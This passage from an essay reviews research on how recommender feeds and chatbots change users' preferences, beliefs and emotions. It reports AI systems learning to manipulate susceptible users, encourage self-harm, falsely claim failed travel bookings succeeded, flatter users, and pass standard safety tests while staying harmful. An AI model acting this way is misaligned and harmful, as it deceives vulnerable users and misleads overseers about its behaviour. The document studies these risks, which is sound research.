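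The researchers then trained a long-term recommender whose reward also depended on how well the items would have suited users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the score based on initial preferences rose to 6.21. Random recommendations are a crude stand-in for life without a feed, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which training would reward changing users' preferences. Their results show what such training can do under those conditions, but they don't measure how often it happens.

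*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) made the strategy easier to see with a simulation. A recommender chose 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. The simulated users became more likely to click on posts from their own side after seeing posts from the opposing side, a trait loosely based on research into polarisation.

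The recommender first tested left-wing users' reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and spent the second half on left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It learned to leave the centrist user's preferences alone, because changing them offered no comparable gain in clicks.

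A much simpler program, which recommended sources at random for a while and then stuck with the most successful one, earned similar rewards. The recommender still learned the polarising strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. Training may therefore produce a harmful strategy even where the company would have lost little by avoiding it.

Designing each model to consider only immediate results may not be enough to prevent this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested such learners in settings where changing future conditions would have improved later results. With standard training, the learners usually didn't exploit this. They often did when the researchers added an outer loop that ran several learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. In a simulated news feed, the outer loop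 led to earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed for weeks and keep the most successful. If one version does well partly because it has changed its users, the test will favour it, even if its ranking model optimises only for the next post. Krueger and colleagues worked with toy environments, so their results suggest this is possible but don't show that it happens on real platforms.

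Outsiders cannot easily tell how far deployed feeds optimise over long horizons. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described long-term optimisation as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta, but said nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurred in practice. The more recent descriptions from X and LinkedIn suggest a shorter horizon, since both companies' models predict how a user will react to individual posts. But a company could choose the weights on those predictions by testing which weights bring users back months later, so the published formulas do not rule out a reward for changing people's tastes.

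### A chatbot that wins over a few users

Training on users' approval can reward manipulation even when the system isn't trained to maximize long-term reward. Suppose a chatbot can reply honestly or manipulatively, and two groups of users approve of its replies with the following probabilities.

| | Honest reply | Manipulative reply |
|---|---|---|
| Most users (98%) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Susceptible users (2%) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

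Being honest with everyone gives an average approval of 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.696. Manipulating everyone gives only 0.410. Being honest with most users and manipulating only the susceptible ones gives 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.704, the highest possible score.

The chatbot does not have to identify susceptible users with certainty. If p is the probability that a particular user is susceptible, manipulation pays when

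0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) > 0.5p + 0.7(1 − p)

This holds when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. With no information about individual users, p is 2% for everyone, and honesty earns more reward on average. A few revealing sentences, or notes saved from earlier conversations, could raise p above the threshold for some users.

Average metrics hardly reveal the change, because 98% of users receive the same replies as before. Approval rises by less than one percentage point. A company would need roughly 50,000 ratings of each version for a good chance of detecting this difference, which would look like an improvement. A standard set of test questions might also miss the problem, since it may not contain the cues that trigger the manipulative replies. To find it, someone would have to test the susceptible group separately, which requires knowing that the group exists and how to recognise it.

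### Experiments with user feedback

This finding comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process.

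At first, all the users gave feedback that the model could exploit, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users said they wanted to do something self-destructive and rewarded the model for encouraging them, it learned to do so. In another setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that failed, and users reacted badly when told of the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask users whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

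The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like setting exploitable. Descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and kept treating almost everyone else appropriately. It could do this even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model scored no worse than before this training.

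Two remedies worked only in part. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A company that relied on those scores would have become more confident in a model that was still harmful. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the travel setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead.

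When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. DISARM, the warning system that read a chatbot's own plan, might therefore be misled about such a model's motive.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated, and the researchers had decided what would please those users. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters if even a small minority of real people would reward harmful replies. That seems plausible, but it leaves open how many such people there are and how easily a model could identify them. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on real people's feedback led models to mislead those people about factual and coding questions.

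A later paper, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), also trains models on the satisfaction of a mixed population. It examines whether such training makes a model readier to endorse people's behaviour in general, or changes how well it distinguishes users who are at fault from those who are not. The distinction matters because a model that cannot tell users apart can only adopt whatever behaviour works best on average. In the example above that is honesty, but if more users enjoyed flattery, flattering everyone would work better.

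*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) shows that sycophancy can also come from training a model to be friendly. This training raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions and by about 11 when users also stated a belief. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that emotional content in a user's message makes a model more sycophantic. Companion chatbots combine a warm manner with emotional conversations, so both results are relevant to Alice.

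### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented real case is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

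The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

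OpenAI had tested the update before its release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update on the basis of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a release.

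The episode supports part of the worked example. Users' approval was one of the rewards, the model probably became more flattering partly as a result, and the problem did not show in the average figures. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model singled out susceptible users. The change was obvious enough for the company to reverse it within days, whereas a version that flattered only 2% of users might have lasted much longer.

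Sycophancy did not disappear with the update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Sycophancy also increased users' trust in the models, which gives companies little commercial reason to reduce it. These results do not show whether training on users' approval caused the sycophancy, or whether any deployed chatbot has learned to treat susceptible users differently.

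In its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, similarly blames short-term evaluations for rewarding affirmation. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would help if users come to regret the flattery. But it could also create the incentive found in the simulated feeds, because a chatbot can raise a user's long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies her. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalisation but acknowledges this risk, warning that a system might gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve them.

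### What the two mechanisms share

Feeds mostly optimise engagement, and Alice could spend an hour on photos that she would rate badly if asked. The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments optimised approval, which may seem safer but depends on what the user believes. The simulated travellers were satisfied because the chatbot had falsely told them that they had a booking.

Feeds and chatbots differ more in how soon influence can be rewarded. A feed gains from changing someone's taste only when she reacts to later posts, so training encourages this only if the reward covers several steps or a selection process has the same effect. A chatbot can influence a user and earn her approval with a single reply. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the harmful behaviour emerged in conversations of one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns did not make it significantly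 worse, perhaps because that training was unstable. A feed can also gain immediately from showing a misleading thumbnail, but someone else has to make the thumbnail.

Both kinds of system can learn to identify susceptible users. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did so by trying out posts and recording clicks, while the chatbot used information it had about each person. Alice's companion has more direct evidence, because she has told it why her evenings feel long. Paid raters are harder to target, since the model usually has no information about the individual rater.

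A shorter horizon would therefore reduce the incentive for a feed but do little for a chatbot. Taking the score from a source that the system cannot influence could work for both. For feeds, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that the system would gain nothing by changing those preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans object to this proposal because a user who develops an interest in politics on her own would keep getting recommendations based on her old tastes. For chatbots, independent raters could judge the replies instead of the user, but they can be misled too, and they may not know what the person in the conversation needs.

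## How far feeds and chatbots change beliefs and choices

A system can have an incentive to change people and still barely change them. Alice might have gone to the concert even if she hadn't seen the party photos or been asked about her evenings. It seems to matter whether either system affected her. That could be because influence has to succeed to count as manipulation, or because it has to do harm.

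### Success and harm

If a chatbot urges someone to buy tickets and they don't, it would be odd to say that it manipulated them into buying. Its messages could still be manipulative, much as a sales pitch can be dishonest even if nobody believes it.

People who test AI systems before release need a definition of manipulation that doesn't depend on actual effects, because the system has not yet affected anyone. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls a system's output manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to subvert or degrade their decision-making. A message can meet these conditions even if a particular reader ignores it.

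The same paper distinguishes process harm, the wrong done by subverting someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, the damage done by what that person then believes or does. If the chatbot manipulated Alice and she had a lovely evening, there was process harm but perhaps no outcome harm. Outcome harm can also occur without process harm. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, and the child turns out to be allergic to it.

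The term "process harm" isn't neutral, however. Cohen, who thinks some manipulation is morally innocent, would deny that manipulation always harms someone in this way.

Researchers can estimate process harm by measuring propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative tactics, and outcome harm by measuring efficacy, which is how much the system's influence changes people. Both estimates are rough, because a person may see through a tactic at once, and a changed belief does harm only if the new belief is worse for someone.

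### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both propensity and efficacy in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

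Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they said how far they supported a proposal. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safer fund and a riskier one, and in health they chose between two fictional supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
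- **Non-explicit steering:** the chatbot had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its instructions told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation.
- **Information cards:** participants turned over cards with short arguments that favoured one side, and did not talk to a chatbot.

Conversations lasted for at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again. They could act on it for free, for example by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. They could also use part of a small bonus to donate to a campaign group, invest in their chosen funds or buy a trial of the supplement. Participants learned afterwards that the groups, funds and supplements were invented.

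The percentages below were calculated from the published counts and odds ratios. "Changed sides" covers only participants who started on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards.

| | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides: policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Changed sides: finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Changed sides: health | 55% | 41% | 46% |
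| Committed money: policy | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Committed money: finance | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Committed money: health | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In policy and finance, both versions of the chatbot changed significantly more minds than the cards. In health, only the explicitly steered version did. Finance was the only area where talking to a chatbot made people significantly more willing to commit money. For actions that cost nothing, the only clear effect was in policy, where about 40% of people who talked to a chatbot signed a petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards.

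Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make effects look larger than they are. In finance, 327 participants in the explicit condition changed sides and 175 did not, while the figures for the cards were 153 and 282:

(327 / 175) ÷ (153 / 282) ≈ 3.44

The odds of changing sides were 3.44 times as high with the chatbot, but the share of people who changed sides was less than twice as high.

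The results also depend on how persuasive the cards were. Among participants who started out neutral or in agreement with the chatbot or cards, the researchers counted a view as strengthened if it moved at least halfway towards full agreement. With explicit steering, the chatbot strengthened the views of 49% of these participants in finance and 59% in health, compared with 17% and 58% for the cards. Relative to the cards, the chatbot therefore appears to have a large effect in finance and almost none in health. The health cards may have been more persuasive because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about medical topics.

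Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. However, these comparisons pooled all three conditions, including the cards, so they show that people in different countries responded differently to the tasks, but not necessarily that a chatbot influences them differently.

The finance figures also help answer whether Alice would have gone anyway. Out of 100 people, about 65 changed sides after talking to the explicitly steered chatbot, and about 35 would have done so after reading the cards instead. So at least 30 of the 65 changed sides because they had the chatbot rather than the cards. But nobody can tell which people they were, and a similar experiment on concert tickets could not show whether Alice herself would have gone anyway.

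### More tactics, but not always more success

To measure how often the chatbot used manipulative tactics, the researchers had a language model search the policy conversations for eight of them, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% without it. Despite using these tactics more often, the explicitly steered chatbot did not change significantly more minds about policy.

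Explicit steering did change more minds in health, and it strengthened more people's existing preferences in both health and finance. The researchers did not count tactics in those domains because they had checked their automated judge only on policy conversations. The frequency of manipulation was thus an unreliable guide to its success, but that doesn't mean manipulation never works.

Results also varied by tactic. Participants were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and a chatbot might appeal to fear because a participant is already resisting.

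Recognising the tactics is also difficult. The automated judge correctly labelled about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of harder ones, and human raters often disagreed with it and with each other. If many of its labels were wrong, a real link between tactics and success could look weaker than it was.

Experiments with simulated users give much neater results. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models talk to a user played by GPT-4o. The more manipulative a model's conversations were, the less the user resisted, with a correlation of about −0.89. But GPT-4o also judged the conversations, and the researchers averaged many of them before calculating the correlation, which removes much of the variation between individuals. A simulated user may also give in to a guilt trip because characters in stories usually do. The experiments with real people are better evidence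 of how people respond, even though their results are messier.

The efficacy results have another limitation. Akbulut and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds, which can result from manipulation, good arguments or both. They acknowledge this by using the term "persuasive efficacy". With non-explicit steering, more than nine in ten replies contained none of the eight tactics, yet the chatbot changed many minds about policy and finance. Some participants may have changed their minds because they learned something about investing.

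Comparing the chatbot with cards doesn't separate these causes, because the chatbot could also answer questions and provide more information. Comparing the two versions of the chatbot comes closer, but both had a hidden goal. To isolate the effect of manipulation, the study would need a third chatbot that openly argued for the same option using only good reasons.

### Persuasion by facts

Other large experiments have measured how persuasive chatbots are without trying to detect manipulation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. They moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale, than people who had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, between 36%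 and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

The researchers tried several ways of making the chatbots more persuasive. Telling the chatbots to provide facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect to 10.6 points from 8.3 with a basic instruction to be persuasive. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out her experiences, did worse than the basic instruction.

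Training for persuasion also made chatbots more persuasive. The researchers built a model that predicted how far each possible reply would change someone's mind, and had the chatbot send the best of at least 12 candidates. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for openly available models. It made a small model that could run on a laptop roughly as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Such training resembles the training on users' approval described earlier, but it scores replies on how persuasive they are.

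The changes that made the chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the chatbots' factual claims were mostly accurate. But when the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors may be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason the chatbots were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

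*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later series of experiments, compared chatbots with ordinary internet users, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers offered most of the human persuaders substantial prizes. Chatbots moved people 13 to 14 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, while the debaters moved them 8.3 points and the canvassers 6.9. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them raised their result to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

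The chatbots' main advantage seems to be volume. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made a chatbot write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were randomly assigned to the slower chatbot, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't separate the effect of fewer claims from that of shorter or slower messages.

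Chatbots also increased donations more than human canvassers did. After a conversation with a chatbot, people gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had discussed something neutral. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence.

But these effects faded within months. Among participants who rated their attitudes again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to give.

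People are harder to persuade about candidates they already know well. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that the conversations increased support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of this increase remained a month later. In a related experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, the effect was at least 10 points, probably because fewer people had firm views on it.

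Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements in 2016 and 2020. The use of factual information was among the best predictors of whether a chatbot persuaded people. The chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates, although they were instructed to stick to the facts.

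Participants in these election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a chatbot can have a considerable effect without hiding its aim. However, people appear to be less persuaded by a chatbot they consider partisan, according to the title of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026).

### Does knowing the person help?

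Alice's companion knew a great deal about her, but the evidence is mixed on whether such knowledge makes a system more persuasive. A 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, discussed by Akbulut and colleagues, found that messages an AI had tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

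In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising a chatbot. One gave it the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for holding it. The other two used training data that also included details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added only 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

Part of the disagreement may arise because the researchers meant different things by personalisation, such as fitting an advertisement to someone's personality or telling a chatbot which party that person supports. Tailoring can also help only if people respond differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) notes that researchers dispute how often they do. If a strong argument convinces nearly everyone, tailoring it to each person adds little.

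A conversation may also reveal most of what a profile would. Someone who objects to a policy usually says why, and the chatbot can then respond to that objection. Adapting to the person could therefore matter even if a profile adds little. The evidence on whether conversation itself helps is mixed. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a single 200-word message, but Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) showed in three experiments with 4,829 people that single messages can have some effect.

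These studies mostly concern strangers who discuss politics once. None tests a companion that recommends something to someone after listening to her worries for weeks. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that manipulated only the most susceptible 2%. The findings are a good reason to doubt that a political profile makes a chatbot irresistible, but they are much weaker evidence about Alice's companion.

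### Experiments on feeds

Researchers usually study feeds by changing the ranking for some users and comparing their attitudes with those of other users weeks or months later. The best-known experiments of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election, with Meta's cooperation.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed in reverse chronological order for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, including more from untrustworthy sources. But the change had no significant effect on their political knowledge, polarisation or other key attitudes. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform, so a large average effect would very likely have been detected.

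Two related experiments changed what people saw on Facebook, with no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), reduced the posts users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some users' feeds, and those users knew less about the news afterwards.

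An experiment on X found that a ranked feed can change opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several issues, including policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Trump, and the war in Ukraine. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch significantly affected which party users identified with.

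Switching off X's ranked feed did not undo its influence, probably because the ranking had changed whom people followed. The ranked feed showed more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news organisations, and it led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following these accounts after they returned to a chronological feed, which then showed them the activists' posts.

This may also explain some of the results from Facebook and Instagram. Most participants there had used ranked feeds for years, so the experiments tested what happens when ranking stops, not when it starts. However, the platforms, years and political circumstances also differed, so the X experiment doesn't show that Facebook's ranking once had a similar effect. Another experiment on X, published by Piccardi and colleagues in 2025, mainly measured feelings towards the opposing party.

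### Why the effects cannot be ranked

The main results are as follows.

| Experiment | Outcome | Comparison | Exposure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement with a political statement | No persuasive conversation | 9 minutes on average | 9.4 points out of 100 |
| Chatbots, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Agreement with a policy | Chat on a neutral topic | Median of 14 minutes | 13 to 14 points, most of it gone after 5–10 months |
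| Chatbots, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donation from a £1 bonus | Chat on a neutral topic | Median of 10 minutes | 21 pence more |
| Chatbots, Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Preference between candidates | Chatbots for Harris or for Trump | About 6 minutes | 2 to 3 points out of 100 |
| Chatbots, Akbulut and colleagues, 2026 | Changing sides | One-sided information cards | At least 5 exchanges | From 6 percentage points fewer (health) to 30 more (finance) |
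| Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues, 2023 | Polarisation, knowledge and other attitudes | Usual ranked feed | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023 | Political attitudes | Usual ranked feed | 3 months | None detected |
| X with ranking switched on, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | Chronological feed | 7 weeks | More conservative on several issues |
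| X with ranking switched off, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | Ranked feed | 7 weeks | No comparable change |

Experiments have found far larger effects for chatbots than for feeds, but most of the chatbot experiments compared persuasion with no persuasion, whereas the feed experiments compared one feed with another. If a ranked feed and a chronological feed both changed people's opinions by the same amount, a feed experiment would find no effect.

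Each chatbot also tried to move people towards a particular position, which the researchers then asked about, whereas Facebook's ranking has no such target. It might show one user more left-wing posts and another more right-wing ones, and the resulting changes in their views could cancel out in the average. Measures of polarisation would detect changes that drove people further apart, but not all changes do. A fairer comparison would give a feed and a chatbot the same goal, for example by having the feed select real posts in favour of a policy and the chatbot argue for it.

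The experiments also measured effects over different periods, which makes the comparison harder. The chatbot experiments measured attitudes right after a conversation that people were paid to have, when the effect was probably strongest. The feed experiments followed people through weeks of ordinary use, during which they also watched television and talked to friends. A small effect of a feed may add up over years or fade as quickly as the effect of a conversation.

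The number of people reached also matters. If a chatbot moved each person it talked to by 10 points but only 1% of voters talked to it, it would move the average voter by 0.1 points. A feed that moved every voter by half a point would have five times that effect, although few experiments could detect a shift that small. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness, and that few people may choose to spend 14 minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot.

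The e-book experiment described earlier comes closest to a fair comparison of chatbots and feeds, and it suggests that one conversation can have a larger immediate effect than one arrangement of options. No one knows whether chatbots change people more than feeds do over months of ordinary use.

### Large effects, good evidence

Even a fair ranking of systems by their effect on people's choices would not show which is more manipulative. Suppose that 30% of people in Alice's position would buy concert tickets without any prompting. One chatbot truthfully tells them that the band has excellent reviews and that tickets are half price, and 60% buy. Another plays on their loneliness, and 33% buy. The second chatbot is the manipulative one, although its effect is only a tenth as large (3 percentage points rather than 30).

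Experiments have found that chatbots are most persuasive when they offer facts, and giving people facts is the usual example of rational persuasion. But the 2026 experiments give reasons to doubt that this persuasion is rational. People could barely tell when a chatbot was making inaccurate claims, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more people. Each claim may add some weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. In the first two cases, people respond to reasons, although these may be false or one-sided. In the third, they rely on a shortcut that a chatbot can exploit by making more claims. Any of these could produce the 13-point effect.

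A false claim does not by itself show that a chatbot manipulated someone. A person who believes a chatbot's invented statistic may still reason well from it. If the chatbot's operator knew the statistic was false, this is deception. If nobody knew, it may be carelessness, and whether that counts as manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, not on how many people changed their minds.

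## When shaping a user's emotions is manipulation

Honest communication often affects people's emotions, sometimes intentionally, so influencing someone's emotions is not manipulation in itself. A doctor who truthfully tells a patient that a lump is malignant frightens him. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine being on the receiving end, which appeals to feeling at least as much as to fact.

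Counting emotional appeals as a form of rational persuasion would avoid this result. But some emotional appeals are clearly manipulative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we would still have to say which ones. The answer matters for both versions of Alice, since Sharely made her envious and the chatbot made her feel cared for.

### Emotions that fit their situation

Fearing something partly means seeing it as dangerous. Feeling guilty means seeing your own conduct as wrong, and feeling grateful means seeing someone as having acted kindly. An emotion fits its situation if things really are that way and the feeling is roughly in proportion. Terror fits meeting a bear but not a moth. But a fitting emotion isn't always useful. A learner driver's nerves may fit the stakes of her test and still make her drive worse.

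This suggests a test that applies Noggle's idea of faulty states of mind to emotions. An emotional influence is suspect if it makes someone feel something that doesn't fit the situation and that feeling then affects what she believes or does.

A picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet is not manipulative. Smoking does cause such damage, so fear and disgust are fitting responses, even if the smoker already knew the facts. The picture may only bring her feelings into line with the size of the risk. A warning that made smokers dread a very rare complication more than lung cancer would be manipulative.

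A sad film is harder to judge, because the viewer cries over a character who never existed. The viewer's sadness may fit the events of the story, or there may be nothing for it to fit. But it seldom changes what she does afterwards, and she bought the ticket partly to feel it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on people's emotions in drama isn't wrong at all. It might be wrong if the film ended with an appeal for donations and viewers gave money because they half believed the heroine was real.

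Guilt trips often fail the test. Mike told Janice that her holiday in New York would make her parents sick with fear, but a grown woman doesn't wrong her parents by taking a holiday. If she had planned to drive there drunk, the same speech would have been fair. Many cases lie in between. A man who hasn't phoned his mother for two months has something to feel guilty about, though probably not enough to make him cancel a trip. People will disagree about how much guilt is too much, so this test also raises the earlier problem of whose standards count.

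The test also flags some innocent people. A coach who convinces a mediocre runner that she is unbeatable gives her more confidence than the facts support, and she may thank him for it. Failing the test is therefore a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that someone did wrong.

Some of Alice's dissatisfaction on Sharely is fitting, because she has spent all her free evenings at home. But suppose she has 21 friends who each go out once a week and post a photo only then. She will see an average of three party photos every evening, although each friend stays in six nights out of seven. Ranking the party photos above everything else strengthens the impression that her friends are usually out. Her envy may fit what each photo shows, but it rests on a mistaken picture of how her friends spend most of their evenings.

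In the chat, Alice's loneliness fits her situation well enough, since her evenings have been lonely and the chatbot didn't exaggerate. Her warmth towards the chatbot is more doubtful, because gratitude for its concern fits only if something was concerned about her.

### Anger in the feed

Experiments on feeds have measured how much emotion posts express and provoke, but not whether that emotion is appropriate. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts each participant followed. Participants went through both sets in random order, rating the emotions each post expressed and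 the emotions it made them feel, and saying whether they wanted to see posts like it.

The ranked posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones and made readers 0.27 standard deviations angrier. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings vary from post to post.) Readers also felt sadder, more anxious and happier, by about 0.1 each, so the ranking amplified emotion in general, and anger most. The differences in anger were larger among political posts, at 0.75 for anger expressed and 0.37 for anger felt. Milli and colleagues had expected ranking to make people happier and less angry, on the theory that platforms keep whatever brings users back.

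Participants liked the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued the ranked political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

What users say they want to see is not a reliable guide to which emotions fit, because people can want to be angrier with their opponents than their opponents deserve. Milli and colleagues simulated a ranking based on users' stated wishes by selecting, from the roughly twenty posts each participant had rated, the ten that the participant most wanted to see. The result was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's ranking, but hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People may also not want to see posts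 that would make them fittingly angry. Anger about a massacre is fitting, for example, but few people enjoy reading about one.

The study has some limits. It compared feeds at a single point in time. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally, and they rated every post, including some they would normally have scrolled past.

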